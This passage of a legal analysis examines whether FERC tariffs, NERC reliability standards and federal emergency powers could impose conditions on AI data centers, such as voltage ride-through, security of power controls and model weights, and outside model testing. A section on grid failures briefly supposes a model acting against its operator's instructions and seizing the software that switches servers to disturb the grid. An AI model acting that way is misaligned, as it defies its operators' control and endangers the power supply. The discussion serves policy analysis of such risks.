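Stewart's exception for costs would cover some consequences of unsafe AI. Suppose a court shut the Virginia campus after an accident and PJM's other customers had to keep paying for lines built to serve it. FERC could guard against this by requiring Dominion, as the Eligible Customer, to post more collateral for a site with a high risk of closing. The amount would have to depend on the risk of an unpaid bill, whatever its cause, so a safe AI developer with weak finances might cost more to connect than a reckless one with plenty of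 cash.

A defender of broader authority could point out that FERC considers wider public interests elsewhere. Stewart himself noted that the commission could weigh conservation, environmental and antitrust questions. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Udall v. Federal Power Comm'n* summarizes a hydropower licensing dispute in which the commission had to explore all issues relevant to the public interest, including wildlife. In *Gulf States Utilities v. FPC* (1973), the Supreme Court held that the commission had to consider antitrust policy when a utility asked permission to issue securities.

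But those cases involved other powers. A company that wants to dam a river needs a federal license for the whole project, and a utility needs federal approval to issue securities under section 204. Connecting a data center requires neither, and the terms of its transmission service fall under sections 205 and 206, which deal with rates, practices that directly affect rates, and discrimination.

Stewart contrasted the power commission with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which did regulate the hiring practices of the broadcasters it licensed. He thought the FCC could justify those rules because it had to ensure that programming reflected the tastes and viewpoints of minority groups, and fair hiring helped it do that. No one had argued that the power commission needed similar rules to promote energy production at reasonable rates. An agency may therefore regulate a subject outside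 its usual field when that helps it carry out its task. FERC would have to show that a safety condition helps to deliver electricity reliably or at a reasonable price.

The federal appeals court in Washington has been strict about what counts as a practice affecting rates. In *California Independent System Operator v. FERC* (2004), FERC had ordered California's grid operator to replace its governing board, whose members the governor had chosen, and argued that the choice of a board was such a "practice." The court disagreed because that reading would cover almost anything a company does. If FERC can't choose the board of a company whose whole business is the grid, it would have difficulty defending a rule about how a customer's tenant develops software.

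### Why AI sites would need an electrical difference

Even a condition that serves FERC's purposes must not discriminate unduly. FERC would therefore need a relevant reason to single out AI sites, such as a difference in the cost of serving them or in their effect on the system.

FERC has such a reason for large loads. In its June order to PJM, it noted that they can use more energy, cluster more closely in one area and behave differently from traditional customers. PJM had warned that high concentrations of large loads could cause voltage and frequency to fluctuate. FERC's suggested definition of a large load reflects these concerns. It depends on size, voltage and the arrangement of the connection, so a large steel mill could qualify and a small AI laboratory would not.

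A condition for "frontier AI sites" would depend on what a site computes rather than how it affects the grid. Two 500 MW campuses could have identical servers and power equipment, with one training a frontier model and the other rendering films. If they draw power in the same way, FERC has no electrical reason to impose a duty on only one of them.

FERC might answer that their demand follows different patterns. A large training run uses many thousands of chips that calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so a site's power draw can rise and fall within seconds. That would justify a separate class for sites with rapid swings in demand. The class should include the film company if its work produced the same pattern, and exclude an AI developer that smoothed its demand with batteries. As FERC ties the class more closely to the electrical problem, the class becomes less useful for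 identifying dangerous AI.

### Reaching the developer through the utility

FERC would also have to decide who must comply. Its June order proposed operating requirements for the transmission customer, which for the Virginia campus is normally Dominion. FERC suggested that this customer might have to send PJM hourly forecasts and live measurements of the load, and pay for equipment that lets PJM disconnect the load.

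This arrangement works fairly well for electrical duties because Dominion can measure power at the point of delivery and see whether the campus complied. It works badly for model testing. PJM would have to require Dominion to ensure, through the campus owner, that the tenant submitted its models to an outside body. Dominion has no access to the models and no staff to judge a test, and its contract may be only with the campus owner. Virginia's commission would also have to allow the necessary terms in the retail service.

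FERC could shorten this chain where state law lets the campus itself buy unbundled transmission as an Eligible Customer. The condition's purpose would still need a basis in the Federal Power Act. PJM could not solve this by proposing the condition itself in a section 205 filing, because FERC can accept only terms for matters it regulates. In October, FERC rejected PJM's curtailment plan partly because the plan placed duties on retail customers.

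### Judges who owe FERC no deference

Until 2024, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, even when the question was how far the agency's own authority extended. Under this *Chevron* doctrine (1984), FERC could have hoped that judges would accept a reasonable but debatable reading of the Act. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

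FERC would still have some discretion. In *Loper Bright*, Chief Justice Roberts recognized that Congress sometimes gives an agency discretion, for example by using a word such as "reasonable". The court then decides the limits of that discretion and whether the agency used it sensibly. Since FERC must keep transmission terms "just and reasonable", it would have room to choose how deep a voltage dip a data center must ride through. But judges would decide whether model testing is a term of transmission service at all. They may find an agency's view persuasive, especially a longstanding one, but the older view hurts FERC here because its predecessor told the NAACP that it lacked this kind of power.

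A second doctrine applies to policies of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected an Environmental Protection Agency plan to cut carbon emissions by shifting electricity generation from coal to gas and renewables. The agency relied on its authority to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. Roberts, writing for six justices, held that a claim this important required clear authorization from Congress. He found it suspicious that the agency had discovered the authority in a little-used provision of an old law, that Congress had repeatedly declined to enact a similar program, and that the agency had no special expertise in deciding how the country should generate its electricity.

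A FERC program for testing AI models would raise similar suspicions. It would rest on a 1935 statute that does not mention computers, and FERC's engineers, economists and lawyers specialize in electricity, not AI evaluation. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill under which the Energy Department would evaluate advanced AI systems, which suggests they thought such a program needed a new law.

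FERC's best response would be that the amount of money at stake doesn't decide the question. It routinely approves rates worth billions of dollars, and the Supreme Court upheld its demand-response rule in *EPSA* despite the rule's large effects on the market. Justice Kagan, dissenting in *West Virginia*, objected that Congress often gives agencies broad powers on purpose, so that they can deal with problems it did not foresee. That argument could help FERC defend a rule about a new kind of electrical load, but it would help less with a rule about what an AI model can do, because even a broad power over electricity is limited to that subject.

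### How the three conditions fare

| Test | Riding through voltage dips | Securing the site and model weights | Outside testing of frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it serve FERC's purposes? | Yes, because a sudden loss of demand disturbs the grid | Yes for the systems that control power draw; no for the weights | Only if the test concerns the site's effect on the grid |
| Is there a reason to single out the site? | Yes, its size and electrical behavior | Yes for power controls, if the site is large enough to matter | Not on electrical grounds |
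| Could Dominion carry the duty? | Yes, by contract and measurement | Partly, though it would need access to the campus's systems | Hardly |
| Would courts want clearer authority? | Probably not | Probably, for anything beyond power controls | Almost certainly |

A ride-through requirement for data centers has a close precedent. In 2005 FERC required large wind farms to stay connected through voltage dips as a term of their connection agreements. Data centers take power from the grid instead of supplying it, so FERC would need the authority over connections assumed here, or would have to put the duty on the transmission customer. It may not have to wait for a new national rule. *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) reported that five operators had filed tariff reforms in November, and FERC can now examine whether their operating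 terms are adequate.

FERC could plausibly require safeguards for the systems that switch servers on and off, control the batteries or operate the breakers, because an intruder could use them to disturb the grid. It has a weaker case for requiring protection of model weights, which usually sit on other systems and can be copied without changing the site's power draw. In the 2021 infrastructure law, Congress directed FERC to create rate incentives for utilities that invest in advanced cybersecurity. That provision covers utilities' own investments, so it would be a weak basis for protecting their customers' trade secrets, including model weights.

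### When a safety failure reaches the grid

FERC's strongest case for a wider reading would start from the power draw. If an intruder, a faulty update or a model acting against its operator's instructions gained control of the software that assigns work to the campus's servers, it could stop and restart them together, making 500 MW of demand repeatedly disappear and return. Several campuses with the same software might do this at once. Grid operators would have to balance the swings with other generation, and some equipment might trip.

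The June order gives this argument a starting point. FERC was concerned that PJM's tariff had no limits on how fast a large load may change its demand. It also raised the possibility that demand could change too quickly for conventional monitoring equipment and that PJM might need faster instruments. If FERC can regulate these swings in demand, it can arguably regulate the systems that cause them. It could ask for tests of the power controls before the campus connects, limits on who may change them, and reports of unexpected swings. If the operator let an AI model manage the servers, FERC could argue that the model was part of the control system and should be tested in that role.

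The argument would extend FERC's authority further into the data center than electricity regulators have usually gone, but only to the model's control over electricity. Tests of whether the same model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it deceives its users, are unrelated to the campus's electricity demand.

FERC would also have to explain why electrical protection was not enough. A battery can absorb a swing in demand, and a breaker can disconnect a site that exceeds its limits. These devices work whether the cause is a rogue model or a broken cooling pump, and Dominion can inspect them without seeing any AI software. FERC could more easily justify requiring a test of the model if engineers showed that software could defeat the devices, or that many sites could fail together faster than operators could respond. It would need evidence of this in the record, and an alarming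 hypothetical would probably not be enough.

An AI model might also harm the grid from a distance, for example by helping an attacker break into a utility's control room. This may be a greater danger than a swing in demand, but it does not depend on where the model's servers get their power, so the terms of one campus's transmission service would be a poor way to address it. FERC's separate authority over reliability standards at least concerns the security of the grid as a whole.

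### Could a president order FERC to act?

Congress designed FERC to be somewhat independent of the White House. The 1977 law that created FERC gives it five commissioners with fixed terms, no more than three of them from one party. The president may remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The law also bars the rest of the Energy Department from supervising FERC's decisions.

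The protection against removal is probably no longer enforceable. In March 2025, President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and another Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to do so, 6–3, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who must be able to remove the officers who exercise it for him. The Court overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners.

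The ruling concerned only the FTC. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists FERC among the agencies with similar removal clauses, which now appear to be on "precarious legal footing". FERC issues binding rules and decides cases, and the Court treated both as executive work. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld removal protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's distinct history. FERC would have trouble claiming a similar exception.

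A president can therefore put heavy pressure on commissioners. How openly he may direct them depends partly on the kind of proceeding. Input from the executive branch is normal in a rulemaking. In a rate case, FERC is supposed to decide on the evidence the parties present, and its rules restrict private contacts about the case. *Supreme Court tees up new test of FERC's political independence* (Farah, 2026) reported that former chairman Mark Christie agreed with *Slaughter* but wondered whether the White House would now tell FERC how to decide rate cases. The current chair, Laura Swett, said the restrictions on private contacts remained in force because they rest on due process. Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, could imagine a president arguing that the restrictions were unconstitutional as applied to him.

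The administration can also try to influence FERC publicly, by filing arguments with it. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) describes a "rare filing at FERC" in which the Energy Department argued for tracking whether large projects go ahead, so that the customers responsible for new generation can pay for it. Other parties can see and answer such a filing, which they can't do with a telephone call from the White House.

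None of this would give FERC authority over AI safety. Roberts based the removal power partly on the president's duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed", but a president who controls the people executing a law can still use only the powers that law grants. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress or the Constitution. If a president replaced all five commissioners with people who wanted every tariff to require model testing, a court would still interpret the Federal Power Act in light of *NAACP*, and under *Loper Bright* it would not have to defer to the commissioners' interpretation.

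Control over commissioners matters most for choices that the Act leaves to them, such as whether to open a proceeding on ride-through, how strict to make the rules and how quickly to finish. A president with the power recognized in *Slaughter* might have replaced the commissioners who rejected Secretary Perry's coal and nuclear plan in January 2018, but their successors would still have needed evidence that the existing tariffs were unlawful. Mass dismissals could also delay the president's plans, because FERC needs three commissioners to conduct business and the Senate must confirm new ones. FERC had too few for about six months in 2017.

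Neither a request for rehearing nor an appeal automatically suspends a FERC order, so an unlawful order could have effects before a court struck it down. A developer in a hurry to connect might submit its models for testing instead of waiting a year or more for a judgment. A president could get some compliance this way, but a developer with time and good lawyers could refuse, and the next president could tell FERC to drop the condition.

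## Can federal reliability standards bind data centers directly?

Tariff terms normally reach a data center through its utility, but Section 215 of the Federal Power Act lets FERC approve mandatory reliability standards and enforce them directly against anyone who uses the high-voltage grid. In 2026, FERC and NERC, the body that writes the standards, began to apply Section 215 to data centers.

Congress added section 215 in 2005, two years after a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The blackout began in Ohio, where power lines sagged into overgrown trees while a software fault disabled a utility's alarms. NERC already published operating rules, but companies followed them voluntarily.

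### Who must comply

Section 215(b)(1) gives FERC jurisdiction over "all users, owners and operators of the bulk-power system" (quoted in Nelson Mullins, *Could Data Centers Become the Next NERC-Regulated Entities?*, 2026). The bulk-power system consists of the facilities and control systems needed to run an interconnected transmission network, and the power from generators needed to keep that network reliable. It excludes local distribution. FERC may use this jurisdiction only to approve reliability standards and enforce compliance with them.

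For those purposes, section 215 covers more of the country than FERC's authority over rates. It applies in every state except Alaska and Hawaii, including all of Texas, most of which lies outside FERC's ordinary jurisdiction over transmission. It also applies to city-owned utilities, cooperatives and federal power agencies, which sections 205 and 206 mostly exempt. However, the federal appeals court in Washington held in *Southwestern Power Administration v. FERC* (2014) that FERC can't fine a federal agency.

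Nobody has tested in court whether a data center is a "user" of the bulk-power system. The statute's text favors FERC, because Congress listed users separately from owners and operators, so the term should cover some entities that are neither. A 500 MW campus that draws power from a transmission substation is an obvious candidate. A data center's lawyers could reply that this reading would make every household with electricity a user too, and that Congress can't have meant to subject them all to NERC's standards. They could add that NERC long acted as if customers were exempt. The law firm Steptoe notes that registration has been based "almost exclusively" on owning or operating generation or transmission.

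FERC can reasonably answer that Section 215 covers many users, while NERC registers only the few that could disturb the grid, just as NERC already leaves out very small generators. Judges would decide what "user" means without deferring to FERC, though they might give some weight to the long practice of not registering customers. But that practice began when few customers were large enough to disturb the grid, and it is weaker evidence than an agency's statement that it lacks a power.

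If FERC is right, a reliability standard can directly bind a retail customer, because section 215 applies based on a party's use of the grid rather than how it buys its electricity. That would remove an obstacle that helped defeat PJM's curtailment plan in October.

### From draft to penalty

A reliability standard starts at NERC, a nonprofit corporation that FERC certified in 2006 to develop these standards. A drafting team writes the text, the public comments, and members of the industry vote. Approval has traditionally required a two-thirds majority, weighted by industry segment, and large electricity customers have their own segment. NERC's board then decides whether to send the standard to FERC.

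FERC may approve a standard if it is just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest. FERC must give due weight to NERC's technical expertise. It can send a standard back to NERC but can't rewrite it. Under section 215(d)(5), it can also order NERC to submit a standard on a specific matter. A president who controlled FERC's commissioners would therefore still need NERC to write the text. NERC has a special procedure for cases in which the industry votes down a standard that FERC has ordered, so industry voters can delay such an order but can't block it forever.

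Each reliability standard lists the functions it covers, such as transmission owner or generator operator, and applies to the companies NERC has registered for those functions. NERC and its regional bodies audit these companies, and NERC can propose penalties, which FERC may review. FERC can also enforce a standard itself.

The maximum penalty is $1,584,648 per violation per day, according to *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026). Actual penalties depend on the harm and on how seriously the company took compliance. Steptoe estimated that under FERC's guidelines, a data center whose violation caused a sudden loss of 1,500 MW would face a $17.5 million penalty, and that a good compliance program could cut a penalty by half or more. A developer spending billions of dollars on a campus could afford that. Section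 215 provides for compliance orders and penalties but does not mention cutting off a violator's power.

### When data centers dropped off the grid together

On July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. The line's automatic controls tried several times to restore it, which produced six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, and the grid's protective equipment cleared each one correctly. But about 1,500 MW of data center demand across 60 connection points and 25 substations dropped off the grid.

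NERC traced the loss to the data centers' own protection systems. When voltage dips, batteries briefly power the servers. Many sites were also set to switch to backup power after three dips within a minute and to stay on it until someone reconnected them by hand. Because the sites used similar settings, they disconnected from the grid together. Generators kept producing power that nobody was using, so frequency and voltage rose. Most of the demand did not return for hours.

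Operators of these sites chose their settings to protect their computers. A widely used industry guideline expects computer equipment to survive a total loss of voltage for only about 20 milliseconds, and a site that stayed connected to a failing grid could lose work or damage its servers. But a battery can protect the servers through a brief fault without the site leaving the grid for hours. The remaining conflict is mostly over how many voltage dips a site should tolerate before it disconnects, and when it should reconnect.

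Dominion's zone lost about another 1,500 MW in a similar event in 2025, Utility Dive reported. On July 22, 2026, nearly 4,000 MW of data center demand disconnected in northern Virginia, according to the American Public Power Association. That is nearly the demand of eight of the 500 MW campuses in our example. PJM and Dominion had to act quickly to bring the system back under control. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, called the cause "a normally cleared fault" and said the data centers were "too sensitive". PJM said these sites may switch to their own generators even during routine disturbances that the grid's protection handles correctly.

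Wilson and colleagues report more than 25 incidents in Texas in which between 100 and 450 MW of large computational load dropped off the grid. Peak demand on the Texas grid is about half of PJM's, so a loss of the same size matters more there. Some of the sites mine cryptocurrency, and NERC published a separate review of those in January 2026.

According to a NERC board paper (2026), planning studies had not predicted these losses of demand. Planners have usually modeled demand as something passive that falls slightly when voltage falls. They had no good model of thousands of servers disconnecting at once because a counter had reached three.

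NERC first tried alerts, issuing recommendations in September 2025 and a Level 3 alert, its highest level, on May 4, 2026. Companies on NERC's registry must report how they respond to a Level 3 alert, but data centers were not on the registry. By then, a NERC working group had concluded that large loads created several high-impact risks that the registered companies "cannot adequately address", as Steptoe quotes it, and had recommended registering the loads.

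### What FERC ordered and NERC proposed

FERC used section 215(d)(5) on July 16, 2026, six days before the largest of the Virginia events. *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) directs NERC to file one or more standards for computational loads by December 31, 2026, and a workplan for a second phase of standards by March 1, 2027. FERC said it also expected the rules for registering those loads by the December deadline.

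NERC had already set itself nearly the same schedule in comments on the Energy Secretary's October 2025 proposal, but FERC wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". FERC left the content of the standards to NERC and did not specify how large a site must be to be covered or how deep a voltage dip it must survive.

NERC's first draft of the registration rules, in April, would have covered sites of at least 20 MW connected at 60 kilovolts or more. NERC raised both thresholds after receiving comments. The version that NERC (2026) presented to Texas grid users in August applies to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more. It covers AI training and deployment, cryptocurrency mining and other data center computing. The voltage threshold is higher than the 69 kilovolts FERC suggested to PJM in June, so a site could count as a large load under PJM's tariff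 without having to register with NERC.

The August version also replaced a single category with two. A Computational Load Owner owns and maintains a site, and a Computational Load Operator operates it. On October 21, NERC asked FERC to approve both categories, according to Troutman Energy Report.

The two categories matter for AI because the company that builds a model often rents the computers it uses. Suppose a property company owns the Virginia campus, a cloud provider runs it, and an AI developer pays the cloud provider for computing time. The property company would probably register as the owner and the cloud provider as the operator. The developer might not register, even if its training run used all 500 MW. NERC's categories are based on who controls a site's electrical behavior, which is often not the company that decides what to train there.

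NERC (2026) invited comments until September 18 on three draft standards for the new categories and on changes to two existing standards that govern how facilities connect to the grid.

| Draft standard | Subject | What it would probably involve for the Virginia campus |
|---|---|---|
| CLO-001-1 | Interconnection, studies and modeling data | Giving Dominion and PJM an accurate model of how the campus responds to disturbances |
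| CLO-002-1 | Operational data and communications | Sending operators information about demand and keeping a line open to them |
| CLO-003-1 | Protection coordination and disturbance monitoring | Matching the settings that disconnect the campus to the grid's own protection, and recording what happens in a fault |

These duties resemble what generators and transmission companies already do. *NERC Computational Load Standards*, from Texas RE, which enforces NERC's standards in Texas, says the drafts rely heavily on existing requirements. The drafts focus on process and omit most technical numbers, so the first phase doesn't specify how long a data center must stay connected at a given voltage, even though failures to stay connected prompted the effort. Texas RE lists the performance of loads during disturbances among the subjects of later standards.

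Other rules may fill the gap sooner. Texas RE's *Large Load Risk* describes eight recommendations in a draft NERC paper, including using Texas's recently adopted ride-through rules as a national baseline. PJM's draft *Minimum Voltage Ride-Through Requirements for Large Computational Loads* (2026) would add ride-through minimums to the planning criteria for its region, with the same thresholds of 50 MW and 100 kilovolts.

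*Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that NERC's standards had passed their final ballot by mid-October but still needed approval from NERC's board and FERC. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, December 2, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November. The standards do not bind any data center until FERC approves them and the registration rules, and the standards take effect.

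### Objections to registering data centers

The industry's most practical objection is the burden of compliance. Steptoe, which advises energy companies, warned in the spring that registration could bring operational and organizational demands far beyond anything data centers had faced. The working group's list included ride-through, limits on how fast demand may change, staff training, and compliance with operators' instructions. Unlike utilities, data center companies would have to hire compliance staff who know NERC's audits.

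NERC's higher thresholds partly address this by exempting many smaller sites, but those sites could still pose a risk together. Twenty 40 MW sites with the same battery settings could disconnect at once, removing 800 MW of demand from the grid, and none would have to register. NERC could later lower the threshold or register groups of sites that behave alike, but either step would bring in more companies that pose little risk individually. Nelson Mullins points out that it is also unclear how far registration could extend to sites on distribution lines.

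Data centers could also object that NERC is singling them out. The proposed categories omit hydrogen plants and other energy-intensive facilities, which can cause similar problems. FERC would have to be satisfied that the difference in treatment is not undue discrimination. NERC can support the distinction by showing that computing sites in particular have repeatedly dropped off the grid together. PJM's draft definition relies more on electrical characteristics, describing large computational loads as facilities whose demand comes substantially through power electronics. Both definitions would treat a frontier AI developer the same as a film studio with the same servers.

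### What a reliability standard may contain

Even a registered data center has to obey a reliability standard only if the standard is valid. Section 215(a)(3) defines a reliability standard as a requirement "to provide for reliable operation of the bulk-power system". Reliable operation means running the parts of that system within their thermal, voltage and stability limits, so that a sudden disturbance, including a cybersecurity incident, does not cause instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading failures. The definition of a standard also lists "cybersecurity protection" among the things standards include.

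Under section 215(i), NERC and FERC may not use section 215 to order anyone to build generation or transmission, or to set standards for the "adequacy or safety of electric facilities or services". Adequacy means having enough power to meet demand. A reliability standard therefore can't require the Virginia campus to bring its own power plant, which was one of the options in PJM's failed plan. States keep their authority over safety, adequacy and reliability, as long as their actions are consistent with federal standards.

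A ride-through requirement fits the definition well. Losing 4,000 MW in an instant is a sudden disturbance, and the requirement would make such a loss less likely. NERC already has standards for how generators stay connected through faults. A data center's operator could argue that the statute's list of what standards include refers to operating "bulk-power system facilities", and that the center's batteries and switches are not part of that system. But the list begins with "includes", which normally introduces examples. And if standards could govern only the grid's own equipment, Congress would have had little reason to make users comply with them.

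Outside testing of frontier models doesn't fit in a reliability standard, for the same reason it doesn't fit in a tariff. The statute's safety clause bars NERC from setting standards for the safety of electric facilities and services, such as rules to prevent shocks and fires. An AI model is not an electric facility or service, so the clause doesn't settle whether NERC could require testing. But the clause makes it harder to argue that Congress wanted NERC to be a general safety regulator. A court would be reluctant to find that NERC can set safety standards for software when it can't set them even for electrical equipment.

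It is difficult to defend model testing by relying on the words "public interest" in the test for approving standards, because under the Supreme Court's decision in *NAACP* those words take their meaning from the purposes of the statute. They also apply only after NERC has submitted something that meets the definition of a reliability standard.

### How far grid cybersecurity standards could reach

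Security is harder to classify because section 215 expressly covers some of it. NERC's mandatory cybersecurity standards are called the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. CIP-002 sorts computer systems into high, medium and low impact according to the harm they could do to the grid. A system is generally covered only if its failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. Other CIP standards set the duties, which include controlling logins, restricting physical access, checking staff backgrounds, watching for intruders and planning for recovery. FERC is still revising these rules. In a March 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026), it took up a new version of CIP-002 while approving the previous one in a separate order.

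The CIP standards don't cover data centers today because data centers aren't registered for any function listed in the standards. Registering them as Computational Load Owners or Operators wouldn't be enough to change that. NERC would also have to add those categories to the CIP standards or write a new CIP standard that covers them. The three draft standards for computational loads deal with other subjects.

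CIP-002 would give NERC a useful precedent for regulating data centers' power controls. It assigns medium-impact status to certain systems that, under common control, can automatically cut off 300 MW or more of customers' demand. Utilities install these systems to protect the grid when frequency or voltage falls too far, but an attacker who triggered one at the wrong moment could cause the imbalance it is meant to prevent. Software that can switch off all the servers on a 500 MW campus has a similar effect on the grid, so NERC could reasonably require the campus to protect its power controls to about the same level.

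Securing power controls would sometimes protect model weights too. The software that assigns work to the servers often runs on the same network as the machines that hold the weights, so an intruder with an administrator's password might be able to stop every job at once or copy the model. If the campus had to secure administrators' accounts and monitor its internal network, it would also block some of the ways a thief could reach the weights.

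But the protection would be accidental and incomplete. An employee with permission to read the weights could copy them without touching the power controls. The campus could also meet the standard by moving its power controls to a separate, well-guarded network. That is good engineering, but it would leave the weights as exposed as before. If the campus relied on batteries and breakers instead, NERC would have little reason to regulate its software.

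A reliability standard could not protect model weights for their own sake, because the statute defines a cybersecurity incident as an act that disrupts, or tries to disrupt, devices and networks "essential to the reliable operation of the bulk power system". The servers that store a model are not essential in that sense, and copying files from them does not disrupt the grid. A stolen model might help attackers break into utilities, but any such attack would be a separate incident on someone else's equipment. If that risk were enough to justify a standard, NERC could regulate any company whose software or research might help a hacker.

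The argument is better where an AI model itself runs the power controls. Its weights would then be part of a system that can move 500 MW, and anyone who altered them could change how the campus behaves in a fault. NERC could require the operator to guard against tampering. It might even have a case for requiring the operator to keep the weights secret, because the CIP standards already protect information that would help an attacker reach or misuse a grid system, and a thief could study a copy of the weights to find inputs that make the controller fail. These requirements would cover only the model that manages the power, not a more capable model training on the servers next to it, and an operator could avoid most of the duty by using a simpler program to run the controls.

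The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, suggested a different route to broader security. Its *Speed for Security Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026) urged FERC to pair faster grid connections with security standards for AI data centers. Developers might accept this exchange willingly, since months of waiting can cost them more than a security program. If FERC put the exchange in a transmission tariff, however, it would need to explain how the security of model weights relates to transmission service. Developers who gained from the exchange would have little reason to sue, but a competitor who fell behind them in the queue might sue.

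## What can Washington order in an emergency or for national defense?

Tariffs and reliability standards take months or years to change. Congress has given the president and the Energy Secretary emergency powers that can take effect within hours. Some of these powers apply to companies that FERC does not normally regulate.

| | Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act | Section 215A of the Federal Power Act | Defense Production Act |
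|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A war, or the Energy Secretary's finding of an electricity emergency | The president's written finding of an attack on the grid or a solar storm, or the imminent danger of one | The president's judgment that an order would promote national defense |
| Who may receive orders | The text names no class of company | NERC, its regional bodies, and owners, users and operators of critical grid facilities | Any company able to do the work or holding the information |
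| What the order may require | Temporary connections, and the generation, delivery, exchange or transmission of electricity | Emergency measures to protect or restore the reliability of those facilities | Priority for certain contracts, allocation of goods and services, and information |
| How long it lasts | As long as the emergency, but at most 90 days at a time if it may conflict with environmental law | 15 days, renewable if the president makes a new finding | No fixed limit, but most of the powers lapse unless Congress renews them |

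### Backup generators at data centers

Section 202(c) is the only one of these powers that the government has used on data centers' power supply. The Secretary may find an emergency because of a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, facilities or fuel, or "other causes", and need not hold a hearing first. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* describes the section as giving broad discretion to require almost any temporary change in how the electricity system operates.

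The states' authority over power plants limits a section 202(c) order less than it limits a tariff. Section 201(b) keeps generating facilities outside federal control "except as specifically provided", and section 202(c) specifically provides for orders about generation.

On January 26, 2026, during a severe winter storm, the Department of Energy granted PJM's request to use backup generators at data centers and other large customers. According to the department's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026), PJM could direct the generators to run only as a last resort, shortly before or during a Level 3 Energy Emergency Alert. Gibson Dunn's *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power* (2026) explains that at Level 3, utilities interrupt ordinary customers and rolling blackouts may follow. The department later extended the order from January 31 to February 2. PJM received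 a similar order on May 18.

When a data center switches to its own generators, the grid has more power for other customers. A federal order to switch would reach the Virginia campus indirectly. Electricity Forum's *DOE Emergency Orders Highlight Grid Risks from Heat and Large Loads* describes one under which the grid operator directs transmission owners, who work with local utilities to get the data centers to switch.

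For a week, PJM had federal permission to make data centers give up grid power before ordinary customers lost theirs. In October, FERC refused to let PJM write a similar priority into its tariff. The January order had a better legal basis because it responded to a specific storm, had an end date and rested on a statute that mentions generation.

The order did not depend on what the servers were computing, and a Secretary who wanted an AI safety condition would have to fit it into the actions that section 202(c) lists. A requirement that data centers ride through voltage dips comes closest to fitting. During a heat wave, the Secretary could arguably order Dominion to limit deliveries to sites that were likely to drop off the grid together. An order to isolate a hacked power controller might also qualify, as a temporary change to a connection. But section 202(c) does not cover testing a model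 for dangerous abilities, even in a serious emergency, because testing is not a connection, generation, delivery, exchange or transmission of electricity.

### Old power plants and the 90-day limit

The department has also used section 202(c) to keep old power plants from closing. On May 23, 2025, Secretary Wright ordered that the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan stay available, eight days before it was due to retire. The plant's owner, Consumers Energy, had spent years arranging replacements, and Michigan's utility commission and the regional grid operator, MISO, had approved the plan.

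That order lasted 90 days, and the department has issued a new one each time the last expired. The seventh came on November 13, 2026. The owner says it has spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*). Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) lists similar orders for plants in Indiana, Colorado and Washington state. Utility Dive reported that by the spring of 2026 the orders covered six plants totaling about 4,300 MW, and that the department had let none lapse. In June the department added the Stanton plant in Florida, which led to another lawsuit, according to E&E News' *Groups sue over DOE order to keep Florida coal plant running*.

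The statute limits emergency orders to 90 days only when they may conflict with environmental law. The Department of Energy may renew these orders for up to 90 days at a time. Congress added the limit in 2015, along with a rule that such orders must keep environmental harm to a minimum. Other emergency orders have no fixed maximum length, although Sidley's *Department of Energy Blocks Shutdown of Coal-Fired Power Plant* (2025) describes 90 days as the general limit.

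The 90-day limit would normally apply to an order to run diesel backup generators, because air permits restrict how long they may run, but probably not to an order about a data center's battery settings. A safety condition could therefore be exempt from the limit, but the Secretary could still impose it only in an emergency and only temporarily.

### What the court counted as an emergency

The Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026), issued in March about the Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania, sets out the department's broad reading of "emergency." Consumer advocates and environmental groups had argued that an emergency must be sudden and require immediate action. The department replied that the word "imminent" does not appear in section 202(c), which lists a shortage of generating facilities separately from a sudden increase in demand. A typical new power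 project takes nearly five years to go from requesting a grid connection to operating, so a Secretary who had to wait until a blackout was imminent could do little to prevent it. The department also cited a 1947 case in which the Federal Power Commission used the section to prevent an expected shortage while supplies were still adequate.

The department's regulation gives this reading some support. Under it, long periods of short supply caused by poor planning can amount to an emergency. But the department expects the affected company to make firm arrangements "so that a continuing emergency order is not needed", according to the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations. That language fits a temporary order that lasts until new supply is available better than a series of orders with no planned end.

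Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several public interest groups challenged the first Campbell order in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. Inside Climate News reported that one judge asked at the May 2026 hearing whether climate change would count as an emergency. If any serious long-term risk counted, a Secretary with different priorities could use the same power to close coal plants.

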